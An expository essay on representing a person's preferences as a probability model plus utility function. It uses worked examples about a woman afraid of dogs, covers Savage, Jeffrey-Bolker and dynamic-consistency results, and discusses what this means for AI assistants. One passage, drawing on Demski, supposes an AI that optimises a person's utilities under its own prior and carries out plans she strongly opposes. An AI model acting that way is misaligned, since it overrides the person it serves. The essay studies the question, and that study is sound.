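# Specifying human preferences as a probability model plus a utility function, and what goes wrong when beliefs resist evidence

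## What the pair consists of and what an AI would do with it

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or should choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard account splits a person's preferences into a set of probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities describe how likely the person thinks each possible state of the world is. The utility function gives each outcome a number, which is larger for outcomes the person values more. Together they imply what the person would choose in any situation they cover, including situations that never come up.

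AI researchers care about this description because it looks like something a designer could give to a machine. An assistant that acts for someone needs a statement of what that person wants, because a list of instructions won't cover unexpected situations. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses "specification problem" to mean the task of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. Computing that behaviour is a separate task, so a definition can count as a specification even if no one could practically compute it. One candidate definition is a probability-utility pair ("the pair"), a prior and a utility function that together describe one person's preferences.

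### States, options and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with a walker who is wondering about an umbrella. States are the ways the world might be that she does not control: it rains or it does not. Options are the things she can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. Each option leads, in each state, to an outcome, such as walking dry but encumbered. The prior is the probability she gives to each state before the evidence under discussion arrives. An option's expected utility is the average utility it might bring her, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

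expected utility of an option = sum, over all states, of (probability of the state × utility of the option's outcome in that state)

The theory recommends the option with the highest total.

The differences between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the chance of rain is 60% and the walker values being dry and free at 10, dry and encumbered at 5, and wet at 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice.

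The philosopher Lara Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 version of the theory is still a standard one, meant an outcome to include everything the chooser cares about. If a walk in terror is worse for someone than a calm walk, then "got across unhurt" is too coarse a description of the outcome, and any single utility assigned to it will be wrong.

### The woman, the park and the dogs

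A woman who is afraid of dogs has two ways to walk to work. She can cross a park, where she will meet one dog, or take a detour where she will meet none. Crossing without a bite has a utility of 10 for her, crossing with a bite has minus 90, and the detour has 6. If p is the probability of a bite, the expected utility of crossing is

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

which is more than 6 exactly when p is below 0.04. She will take the park if she expects fewer than one bite in 25 crossings.

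She considers two hypotheses about dogs. Either they are dangerous and bite in 20% of meetings, or they are safe and bite in 0.1%. She starts out 90% sure that they are dangerous. Her probability of a bite on the next crossing is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.1801, and crossing has an expected utility of about minus 8, far below that of the detour.

Now she meets a dog and it does her no harm. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update on this evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A harmless meeting has a probability of 0.8 under the danger hypothesis and 0.999 under the safety hypothesis.

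- Dangerous: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Safe: 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999
- Rescaled: 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.0999) = 0.878

Her posterior, the probability she assigns to "dangerous" after seeing the evidence, is 87.8%. Meeting one quiet dog has changed it by about two percentage points. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next meeting.

Odds make the long run easier to follow. She begins at 9 to 1 for dangerous, and each harmless meeting multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.801. Her chance of a bite drops below 0.04 once her probability for dangerous drops below 0.196, or odds of about 0.244 to 1. After n harmless meetings her odds are 9 × 0.801ⁿ, which equals 0.244 when n is about 16.2, so it takes 17 harmless meetings to get below that level.

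| Harmless meetings so far | Probability that dogs are dangerous | Chance of a bite on the next crossing | Expected utility of crossing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 18.0% | −8.01 | detour (6) |
| 1 | 87.8% | 17.6% | −7.58 | detour (6) |
| 5 | 74.8% | 15.0% | −4.98 | detour (6) |
| 10 | 49.4% | 9.9% | 0.07 | detour (6) |
| 16 | 20.5% | 4.2% | 5.83 | detour (6) |
| 17 | 17.1% | 3.5% | 6.50 | cross |

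She does not need to become convinced that dogs are safe. When she first crosses, she still thinks there is about a one in six chance that they are dangerous.

The figure of 17 applies to someone who looks only one walk ahead. A person who plans further has a reason to cross earlier, because she also learns something by crossing. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that an expected-utility maximiser values information only for the better choices it makes possible. Suppose the woman has had 16 harmless meetings, has two walks left, and will meet dogs only in the park. Crossing today is worth 0.17 less than the detour, but there is a 96% chance that today's dog leaves her alone, and then crossing tomorrow is worth 6.50. Over the two walks, crossing today has an expected total of 12.30, against 12 for taking the detour twice, so she should cross one meeting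 sooner.

### From the pair to a whole policy

A policy is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history of observations. Deriving a policy from the pair requires a prior that contains more than the initial probabilities of 90% and 10%. In Levine's formal version, the agent has a world-model, which covers how likely each state is to produce each observation and how actions change the world. For the woman in the park, this means her prior includes the bite rates of 20% and 0.1%. Together with the utility function, this prior determines the policy, which is to update by Bayes' rule after each history and take the option with the highest expected utility.

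The pair also covers histories nobody has seen. One bite would multiply her odds for dangerous by 200, because a bite is 200 times as likely under the danger hypothesis. If she looks only one walk ahead, she would need 41 harmless meetings before she crossed if she had been bitten once, and 64 if she had been bitten twice. The order of the meetings makes no difference. Twenty meetings, each with or without a bite, can unfold in more than a million ways, and six numbers (one opening probability, two bite rates, three utilities) determine what she does after every one of them. Needing so few numbers is the pair's great attraction, and it depends entirely on the assumption that she uses Bayes' rule to get from any history to her beliefs.

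In theory, the same construction extends to more general agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and which plans with a posterior that it updates after each observation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for the mixture of environments given by its prior, so a different prior can produce a different agent. AIXI normally pursues a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces that sum with a general utility function and shows that some utility functions have no best policy. For example, if an agent ought to act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step, then for any policy that acts, there is a better one that acts later. The pair also leaves the choice open in the more ordinary case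 where two options have equal expected utility.

### Why an AI would need the beliefs as well

In Shah's account of ambitious value learning, an AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises its expected value, aiming to do better for people than they could do themselves. That objective includes what a person values but not a prior representing what they believe. There are two reasons to consider adding one.

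An assistant has to predict what the person would want after learning something, and the woman's utilities alone are not enough for that. A neighbour with exactly her utilities, but an even prior between dangerous and safe, would cross after 7 harmless meetings. An assistant planning both their routes for the coming month cannot tell the two apart if it knows only their utilities. *More Than Irrational* (2025) builds this requirement into a model of AI assistance, in which the AI must keep an accurate running estimate of the person's cognitive state to predict what she will do next and to judge whether its help is any good.

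The other reason is that nobody can pursue utility directly. An agent that is uncertain what its actions will lead to can only pursue expected utility, which requires probabilities. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is friendly, but if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that even an AI that has learned a person's utility function without error must optimise it according to some prior, and if that prior differs enough from the person's own, the AI can carry out plans that she strongly opposes. In the discussion below the essay, Demski suggests, with some reservations, that one could call utility the true target and expected utility the proxy that decision theory has to use.

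Suppose the woman's assistant has years of bite records for the park and is practically certain that dogs are safe. Crossing on the first morning is worth 9.9 to her by the assistant's probabilities and minus 8 by her own. Both calculations use the same utilities, so a specification that lists only utilities leaves out the probabilities, which are what they disagree about. It is harder to say whether the assistant should use its own probabilities or hers. One reader of Demski's essay objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket whatever its owner believes.

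### Description, standard, objective

People use the pair in three ways, and it can fail in one while working well in another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find all three in current practice and criticise each separately.

An economist or psychologist may use the pair to describe behaviour, in which case the test is whether people act as it implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations. Describing behaviour can mean predicting it or working out what the person believes and desires. Buchak imagines someone who generally carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, but who once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. A theorist making predictions will add such departures to the model if they recur, while one inferring beliefs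 and desires will look for the nearest consistent set of preferences and treat the exception as a slip.

A philosopher may use the pair as a standard of rationality. People's failure to meet that standard does not refute it, any more than bad arithmetic refutes addition. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, criticizes those who dismiss the theory merely because people deviate from Bayesian updating. These critics mistake a recommendation about how to reason for a description of how people do reason. They would need to argue, as some have, that rational people may depart from the theory.

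A designer may also use the pair as an AI's objective, so that the machine acts to raise the expected utility the pair defines. This use depends on both of the others. The designer usually gets the numbers from the person's behaviour, which treats the pair as a description. The machine then acts on those numbers even where her behaviour departs from them, which treats the pair as a standard she would accept. Predicting her walks well is not enough to show that she would accept the pair as a standard for them.

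Reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak finds mostly convincing his argument that no single version of decision theory can guide a person's choices, assess them, and also explain and predict them. Explaining a choice requires describing the options as the person sees them, even if she sees them differently under two wordings of the same facts. Assessing it may require treating the two wordings as equivalent. Bermúdez concludes that the theory fails at each of these jobs, but Buchak disagrees, since different versions might serve different purposes. The right lesson for a designer is probably to decide which job the pair is meant to do before asking whether it fits.

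Suppose the woman has met 200 dogs without being bitten and still takes the detour every morning. By Bayes' rule, her probability that dogs are dangerous should have fallen below one in a billion billion, and crossing the park should be worth 9.9 to her, compared with 6 for the detour. She may have a trapped prior, a belief so strong that it distorts how she interprets each new experience, so evidence doesn't correct it. Or the six numbers may never have been right. An assistant that acts on the original pair will send her through the park, while one that copies her habits will keep her on the detour for the rest of her life. The assistant's designer has to decide what to write down as her preferences.

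## Separating probability from utility: what choices can and cannot settle

Calling the woman's fear of dogs a trapped prior is a claim about her beliefs, but an assistant mostly sees her choices. Decision theorists have proved several theorems that lead from choices to beliefs and values. Each shows that if a person's ranking of options satisfies certain conditions, called axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. These theorems are a designer's justification for describing someone by a pair, a probability model and a utility function. But many pairs can fit the same ranking, and they can imply different beliefs.

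### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: probabilities given in advance

In the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the options are lotteries, which give each outcome a stated chance. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for her, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
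- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when she mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third lottery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory explains that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if some utility function represents it as maximising expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so only its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

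Continuity also suggests a way to measure utilities. An experimenter offers the woman a lottery between crossing the park unharmed and getting bitten on the way, and raises the chance of the unharmed crossing until she likes the lottery exactly as much as the detour. With her utilities, this happens at 96%. Because the experimenter tells her the chances, her answer doesn't depend on how likely she thinks dogs are to bite. The theorem therefore provides a way to measure her values but not her beliefs.

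Many people break the independence axiom. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 66 pay $2,400, 33 pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. They also prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over these sums fits both.

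### Savage: beliefs from bets

Nobody tells the woman the chance of a bite. Leonard Savage's theorem covers choices like hers, where the probabilities have to come from the person. Savage calls options acts, and the person must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. In words, Savage's six axioms are:

- Her ranking is complete and transitive.
- When she compares two acts, she ignores the states in which they have the same outcome (the "sure thing principle").
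- Learning which state obtains does not change how she ranks the outcomes.
- If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do the same with any other prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them, however drastically, leaves her preference as it was.

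The fourth axiom lets us infer beliefs from bets. Suppose the woman can win £100 if the next dog bites, or £100 if a card drawn from a full pack is a spade. If she picks the card, Savage's method implies that she thinks a bite is less than 25% likely.

If a ranking satisfies all six of Savage's axioms, it determines exactly one probability function over the states and a utility function over outcomes that is unique up to a positive linear transformation. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) calls this uniqueness claim correct but significantly incomplete. The probability function is unique only among probability-utility pairs in which each outcome has the same utility in every state, which the axioms do not guarantee. They require a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but £100 can be better than nothing in two states and still matter four times as much in one as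 in the other. Utility that varies with the state is called state-dependent.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses a version of an example from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. Illness has paralysed a man, and his wife does not know if he will recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think his recovery is 90% likely. But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies a probability of 75%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

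### Two sets of beliefs behind one ranking

The wife's case is an instance of a general trick. Take two equally likely states, and let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of an option's outcomes in them. Now change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, multiply every utility in the first state by 0.625, and multiply every utility in the second by 2.5:

0.8 × 0.625u₁ + 0.2 × 2.5u₂ = 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂

Every option keeps its expected utility, so the ranking cannot change.

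The woman's neighbour has her utilities but starts out thinking that dogs are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. For him, crossing the park has an expected utility of minus 10 if dogs are dangerous and 9.9 if they are safe, while the detour has 6 in either case. An observer could instead describe him as 80% sure that dogs are dangerous, with everything mattering less to him if they are dangerous and more if they are safe. Crossing then has an expected utility of minus 6.25 if dogs are dangerous and 24.75 if they are safe, and the detour has 3.75 and 15 respectively. Under both descriptions, the overall expected utility is minus 0.05 for crossing and 6 for the detour.

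The figure of 0.8 is arbitrary. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, and Baccelli both give the general formula. If the original prior gives every state a nonzero probability, any other prior that does so will fit the same choices, provided each state's utilities are multiplied by its old probability and divided by its new one. Baccelli concludes that one could describe all of Savage's decision-makers as sharing a single prior. The woman who starts out 90% sure that dogs are dangerous could also be described as having a 50% prior, with her utilities multiplied by 1.8 in the dangerous world and 0.2 in the safe one.

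Even certainty is hard to detect from choices, because someone who is sure that dogs are safe makes the same choices as someone who thinks they may be dangerous but does not mind what happens to her if they are. Choices reveal more about desires than about beliefs. Baccelli points out that, within each state where a person's choices matter to her, rescaling does not change the order of the outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps between them or her aversion to risk.

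Savage's use of a single utility function for all states is therefore a convention, and a person's choices do not support it. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), choices can show whether any probability model paired with a state-independent utility function fits them, but showing that this pair is the person's actual one requires further data.

Financial analysts use this freedom deliberately every day when they price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities, an example mentioned by a commenter on Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and an extra pound is worth twice as much to an investor in a slump. For small bets, the investor will pay the same prices as someone who values every pound equally but thinks the chance of a slump is two-thirds.

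### Jeffrey and Bolker: both parts, without uniqueness

One apparent remedy is to include the state in the description of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry considers someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. The value of lemonade depends on the weather, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage requires people to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which now includes getting "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Describing what matters more completely in the outcomes creates more of these nonsensical assignments.

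Richard Jeffrey's theory does not need them. People rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I cross the park", and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that proposition. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, explains how it relates to the classical models. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the person must always be able to divide a proposition into finer ones. Two further axioms do most of the work:

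- Averaging: if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse.
- Impartiality: take two equally good propositions that cannot both be true. Join each by "or" to a third that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If the two results are equally good for one such third proposition, they are equally good for all of them.

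The impartiality axiom provides a test of equal probability. If p and q are equally good and r is better, "p or r" is better than "q or r" when p is less likely than q, because r then accounts for more of the combination's probability. In defense of the axiom, Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it".

These axioms guarantee that a suitable pair exists, but they do not make it unique. If probabilities P and utilities U fit the ranking, so does every pair of the form

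P′ = P × (cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants that meet three conditions. To preserve the ranking, ad − bc must be positive. To keep the new probabilities positive, cU + d must be positive for every proposition in the ranking. And for the proposition that is certain to be true, cU + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

This works because probabilities add across mutually exclusive propositions, and so do probabilities multiplied by utilities. P′ is a linear combination of these two quantities, so it adds in the same way. P′ × U′ is also such a combination, which makes U′ a proper average under the new probabilities. U′ rises whenever U does, so the ranking stays the same.

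Suppose two equally likely states have utilities 1 and −1, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The good state's probability becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its utility 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. The bad state's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its utility −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2. The average utility is still zero, but a description of a person with balanced expectations has become one of an optimist who minds bad outcomes more.

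The two descriptions can even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Suppose a random draw, which the person does not care about, comes up positive 80% of the time. "The good state, and a positive draw" originally has a probability of 0.4, less than the bad state's 0.5. After the transformation, its probability is 0.6, more than the bad state's 0.25.

This freedom is narrower than the freedom to rescale each state separately, because the probabilities can only shift towards what the person likes or away from it. If her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be zero, since any other value would make some probability negative. The probabilities would then be unique.

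Demski gives an example in which the tilt has odd consequences. A traveller can go left or right. In Left World the left path has utility 1 and the right path −1, while in Right World the left path has −0.5 and the right path 0.5. The worlds are equally likely, and the choice of path is no evidence of which one the traveller is in. Demski then applies a Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, a 30-degree rotation of a graph with probability on one axis and probability times utility on the other. Going left is still the better choice, but it is now evidence for being in Right World, which has a probability of about 75% given that choice.

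A commenter could not see how the traveller's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird, but thought that axioms like Savage's, which rule out such transformations, were cheating. The oddity does seem a good reason to reject the second description of the traveller, but it is a reason based on what people sensibly believe, and we could not learn it from any path the traveller chose.

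### Why updating does not separate them

In the exchange with Demski about whose beliefs an AI should use, Rohin Shah tentatively suggested that probabilities change in response to new information but idealised utilities do not. If so, an observer might be able to tell the two apart by watching the person learn.

The neighbour example shows why this fails. Description A combines the even prior with his ordinary utilities, and description B combines the 80% prior with rescaled utilities. Both use Bayes' rule with the same bite rates.

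| Harmless meetings | A: probability of dangerous | A: crossing / detour | B: probability of dangerous | B: crossing / detour | Better option on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.05 / 6.00 | 80.0% | −0.05 / 6.00 | detour |
| 6 | 20.9% | 5.75 / 6.00 | 51.3% | 8.84 / 9.22 | detour |
| 7 | 17.4% | 6.43 / 6.00 | 45.8% | 10.55 / 9.85 | cross |

By the time he starts crossing, he has become fairly confident under A that dogs are safe, while under B he still thinks the odds are about even.

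The agreement holds for any evidence. Suppose the evidence has probability L₁ if dogs are dangerous and L₂ if they are safe. An option's expected utility after updating is then

on A: (0.5L₁u₁ + 0.5L₂u₂) ÷ (0.5L₁ + 0.5L₂)

on B: (0.8L₁ × 0.625u₁ + 0.2L₂ × 2.5u₂) ÷ (0.8L₁ + 0.2L₂)

The numerators are equal. The denominators differ, but each is positive and the same for every option, so dividing by it cannot change which option is best. Jeffrey-Bolker transformations also preserve the ranking of options after updating, because the transformed utilities still increase with the original ones once both descriptions take the evidence into account.

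Shah's suggestion is true of each description taken separately, since in both the probabilities change and the utilities don't. An observer can learn from this what role each part plays, but not whether the neighbour began at 50% or 80%.

### What could separate them

The simplest extra evidence is what people say they believe. We could ask the neighbour how likely it is that dogs are dangerous. He would say 50% if description A is right and 80% if B is, assuming he knows his own mind and answers honestly. Some philosophers would welcome such evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, James Joyce thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preference alone to reveal a unique set of beliefs. He shows that adding conditions on which propositions the person finds more likely makes the Jeffrey-Bolker probabilities unique. In his 1997 dissertation, *The Representation of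 Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley looks for the missing information in people's attitudes to conditional statements. He later proved uniqueness for a version of Jeffrey's theory that includes them.

Another approach is to assume that some outcomes are worth the same in every state. Two such outcomes of unequal value are enough to identify the neighbour's probabilities, because the gap between them gives a common unit of utility. If £100 and nothing are such outcomes for him, bets for £100 reveal his probabilities. One such outcome is not enough. Description B can be adjusted so that the detour is worth 6 in both worlds, by adding 2.25 to every utility in the world where dogs are dangerous and subtracting 9 from every utility in the world where they are safe. Crossing is then worth −4 in the dangerous world and 15.75 in the safe one. The neighbour is still 80% sure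 that dogs are dangerous, and his choices are the same. Savage's convention assumes that every outcome is worth the same in every state, so a designer who assumes this about only two carefully chosen outcomes assumes much less.

Tsakas applies the assumption elsewhere. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. Bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers therefore compare money with money in the same state, as do bets that pay only if he does not.

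Suppose these bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he did not. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) must equal the known 50%, so r is 0.5. She therefore gives him a 40% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also her belief about his recovery without any trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug has no effect, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal and the equation no longer determines r. The drug must also have no side effects that she would care about. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, which also replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

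Choices can also separate the descriptions when people can influence the state. Suppose the council offers to train every dog, which would certainly make them safe but leave the neighbour with only a muddy walk. On description A, that walk has a utility of 4 in the safe world and the detour has a utility of 6, so he should refuse. On B, the same walk has a utility of 10, so he should accept. Economists have used this idea since the 1960s. In Karni's theory, which builds on it, people receive information and then choose bets, along with actions that can change how likely various effects are. The theory identifies bets whose payoffs exactly offset the direct impact of each effect. These bets supply the common unit that Savage had to assume, and with Bayesian updating they yield a unique prior.

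Updating can help separate probability from utility when it is combined with other data. Jay Lu's method, which Tsakas calls very promising, combines it with records of how a person's choices vary at random under different kinds of information, but this may take a lot of data. For a designer with one user and a few months of walks, it is probably more realistic to ask about beliefs and check the answers against a few well-chosen bets.

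### Probability as a measure of caring

Some people conclude that probability and utility may not be distinct. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four interpretations of the probabilities a person assigns to possible worlds. They could be beliefs about which world is real or, if all the worlds are real, about which one the person is in. They could measure how real each world is. Or, if all the worlds are real, they could measure how much the person cares about each.

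Dai leans towards the last because any choice of prior seems partly arbitrary. A prior held before any observation should represent complete ignorance, but every way of writing one down seems to include some information. For example, a prior that favours worlds a simple computer program could generate depends on the choice of programming language. This arbitrariness is a problem if the prior is a belief about reality, but not if it expresses values, which people are allowed to hold arbitrarily.

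The theorems give this view some support. Description A becomes description B in the dangerous world if we multiply that world's probability by 1.6 and divide its utilities by 1.6. One could read the 1.6 as either extra belief or extra concern. Demski credits Vladimir Nesov with observing in 2009 that probability and utility can be mixed in different ways without changing the preferences they express.

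One reader objected to Dai that if there is no fact about which world is real, people might as well adopt a prior that everything will turn out as they wish. Dai replied that a person's preferences already determine how much she cares about each world, so she has no more reason to switch to a wishful prior than to give every outcome infinite utility. Dai also asked whether the reader would spend all their money on lottery tickets if convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, the reader must already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The reader called this a good point but said they remembered that wishing had failed whenever they tried it, which seemed like evidence about the world they were in.

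A commenter on Demski's essay objects to merging probability with utility on different grounds, preferring the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives the rules of probability from consistency between beliefs before introducing utility. *What does probability really mean* (2022) reports that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though its author has reservations about it.

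For someone writing a specification, the best reason to separate belief from caring is probably that beliefs can be wrong. If the neighbour's 80% is a belief and the park's bite records show that almost all its dogs are harmless, he is mistaken and would presumably want to correct the number. If the 80% measures how much he cares about what happens in a world of dangerous dogs, the records do not show that he cares too much.

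## Checking what the pair assumes about learning

Savage's axioms apply to a person's ranking of options at a single moment. They don't restrict how that ranking changes over time, so the woman who has met 200 quiet dogs and still takes the detour breaks none of them. The pair connects her rankings over time only through Bayes' rule, so a designer who specifies a pair for her is also claiming that she learns by that rule.

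### Why the best plan needs Bayes' rule

Suppose the woman meets dogs outside the shops whichever way she walks to work, so her route does not affect what she learns. On the first morning, her assistant asks for a plan. Which way will she walk after one quiet dog, after 17, or after 16 quiet dogs and a bite? Her prior gives each of these histories a probability, so it also gives every plan an expected utility:

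expected utility of a plan = sum, over all histories and states, of (prior probability of the state × probability of the history in that state × utility in that state of the option planned for that history)

Three steps lead from this sum to Bayes' rule.

1. The option planned for a history appears only in that history's part of the sum, so she can pick the best option for each history separately.
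2. The prior probability of a state times the probability of the history in that state equals the overall probability of the history times the posterior probability of the state. Each history's part of the sum is therefore the history's probability times the option's expected utility under the posterior.
3. The history's probability is the same for every option. As long as it is above zero, it cannot affect which option is best, so the best plan contains exactly the choices she would make by updating with Bayes' rule and then maximising expected utility.

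One possible history is that she meets 17 dogs and all are quiet. On the first morning, she gives a probability of 0.0203 to dogs being dangerous and all 17 being quiet, and 0.0983 to dogs being safe and all 17 being quiet. Crossing is worth −10 if dogs are dangerous and 9.9 if they are safe. Planning to cross after this history adds 0.771 to the plan's expected utility, while planning the detour adds 0.711. Dividing both by the history's probability of 0.1186 gives 6.50 and 6, the values a Bayesian would compute after meeting the 17th dog.

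Now suppose she meets the 17 quiet dogs and is still 90% sure that dogs are dangerous. Crossing looks worth −8.01 to her, so she takes the detour. Her opinion of dogs and her utilities haven't changed since the first morning, yet she has abandoned the plan she thought was best that morning.

Smaller errors can go unnoticed. After 17 quiet dogs, Bayes' rule gives a 17.1% probability that dogs are dangerous. She switches routes at 19.6%, so if she ended up at 19% instead, she would still cross. But she would also pay 18p for a ticket worth £1 if dogs are dangerous, which she had planned to refuse. Whenever a person's posterior differs from the Bayesian one, a ticket priced between the two will expose the difference.

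The argument covers every history except those to which she gave zero probability. After such a history, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and her choice would make no difference to the value of the plan.

An agent could also choose its whole policy at the start and never update. A contributor to the online discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* suspects that such an "updateless" agent could avoid trapped priors, because it judges policies by a fixed criterion. This proposal for building a machine is appealing because, as the derivation shows, the pair defines a best policy no matter how the woman herself learns, though that policy describes her only if she follows it.

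### Dynamic consistency and the theorems behind it

Dynamic consistency means choosing later what one would earlier have planned to choose in that situation. Hanany and Klibanoff call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If two plans differ only in what the woman does after meeting 17 quiet dogs, and beforehand she prefers the plan in which she crosses, dynamic consistency requires that she still prefer to cross once she has met them.

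Savage's sure-thing principle makes this condition workable. Under the principle, she compares two plans only on the histories where they differ, so her first-morning ranking of plans already contains a ranking of options for each history. That ranking uses the conditional probabilities given by Bayes' rule. If her later ranking must match it on every pair of options, and her utilities have not changed, then her later probabilities must match those conditional probabilities.

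Economists relied on this result for years before anyone proved it in full. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms. The paper gave the first explicit proof of the link between Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency in a setting where all the probabilities come from the person's own preferences. Epstein and Schneider (2003) give the usual statement of the link, which is that if a person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory at every time and after every event, those preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule.

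Giving up the sure-thing principle, which is close to the independence axiom that people break in Allais's example, is not enough to avoid Bayes' rule. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) kept Savage's other axioms, added dynamic consistency, and found that the updating rule still had to be Bayesian.

These results also rely on a condition called consequentialism. The economist Spyros Galanis defines it to mean that a person's preferences after an event must not depend on past actions, payoffs she missed or events that did not happen. Expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both conditions. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones, whom economists call ambiguity averse, often cannot satisfy both.

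*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment on choices of this kind and rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. It sorts those who departed from expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. Resolute people stick to their original plan even when they would now prefer another, naive people do not foresee that they will abandon their plan, and sophisticated people foresee this and plan around it. Resolute people make it harder for a designer to tell from actions whether beliefs have changed. If the woman crosses on the 18th morning because she promised herself she would, her crossing looks Bayesian even if her beliefs are the same as before.

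### Bayesian about what?

Dynamic consistency shows that a person updates by Bayes' rule on some set of likelihoods, but they need not be the ones an observer has in mind. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study the difference. In their setting, someone hears how likely a source is to send each signal in each state, and then receives a signal. She ranks options by expected utility before and after, with the same utility function, and nothing in the setting forces the two sets of beliefs to be related. They then impose five axioms, which in words are:

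- If she would prefer one option after a given signal from source A, and also after the same signal from source B, she prefers it when chance decides which source sent the signal.
- When two options differ only in certain states, only the signal's likelihoods in those states affect how she compares them.
- Making a signal rarer by the same proportion in every state does not change her response to it ("homogeneity").
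- Making a signal less informative moves her ranking back towards the one she had before it.
- Her beliefs respond to at least some sources.

Someone who satisfies all five conditions updates by Bayes' rule on exactly the likelihoods she heard. Noor and Yang's main result is that without homogeneity, she still updates by Bayes' rule, but on a mixture of the stated likelihoods and an alternative theory of where the signal came from. The weight on the stated likelihoods measures her trust in the source.

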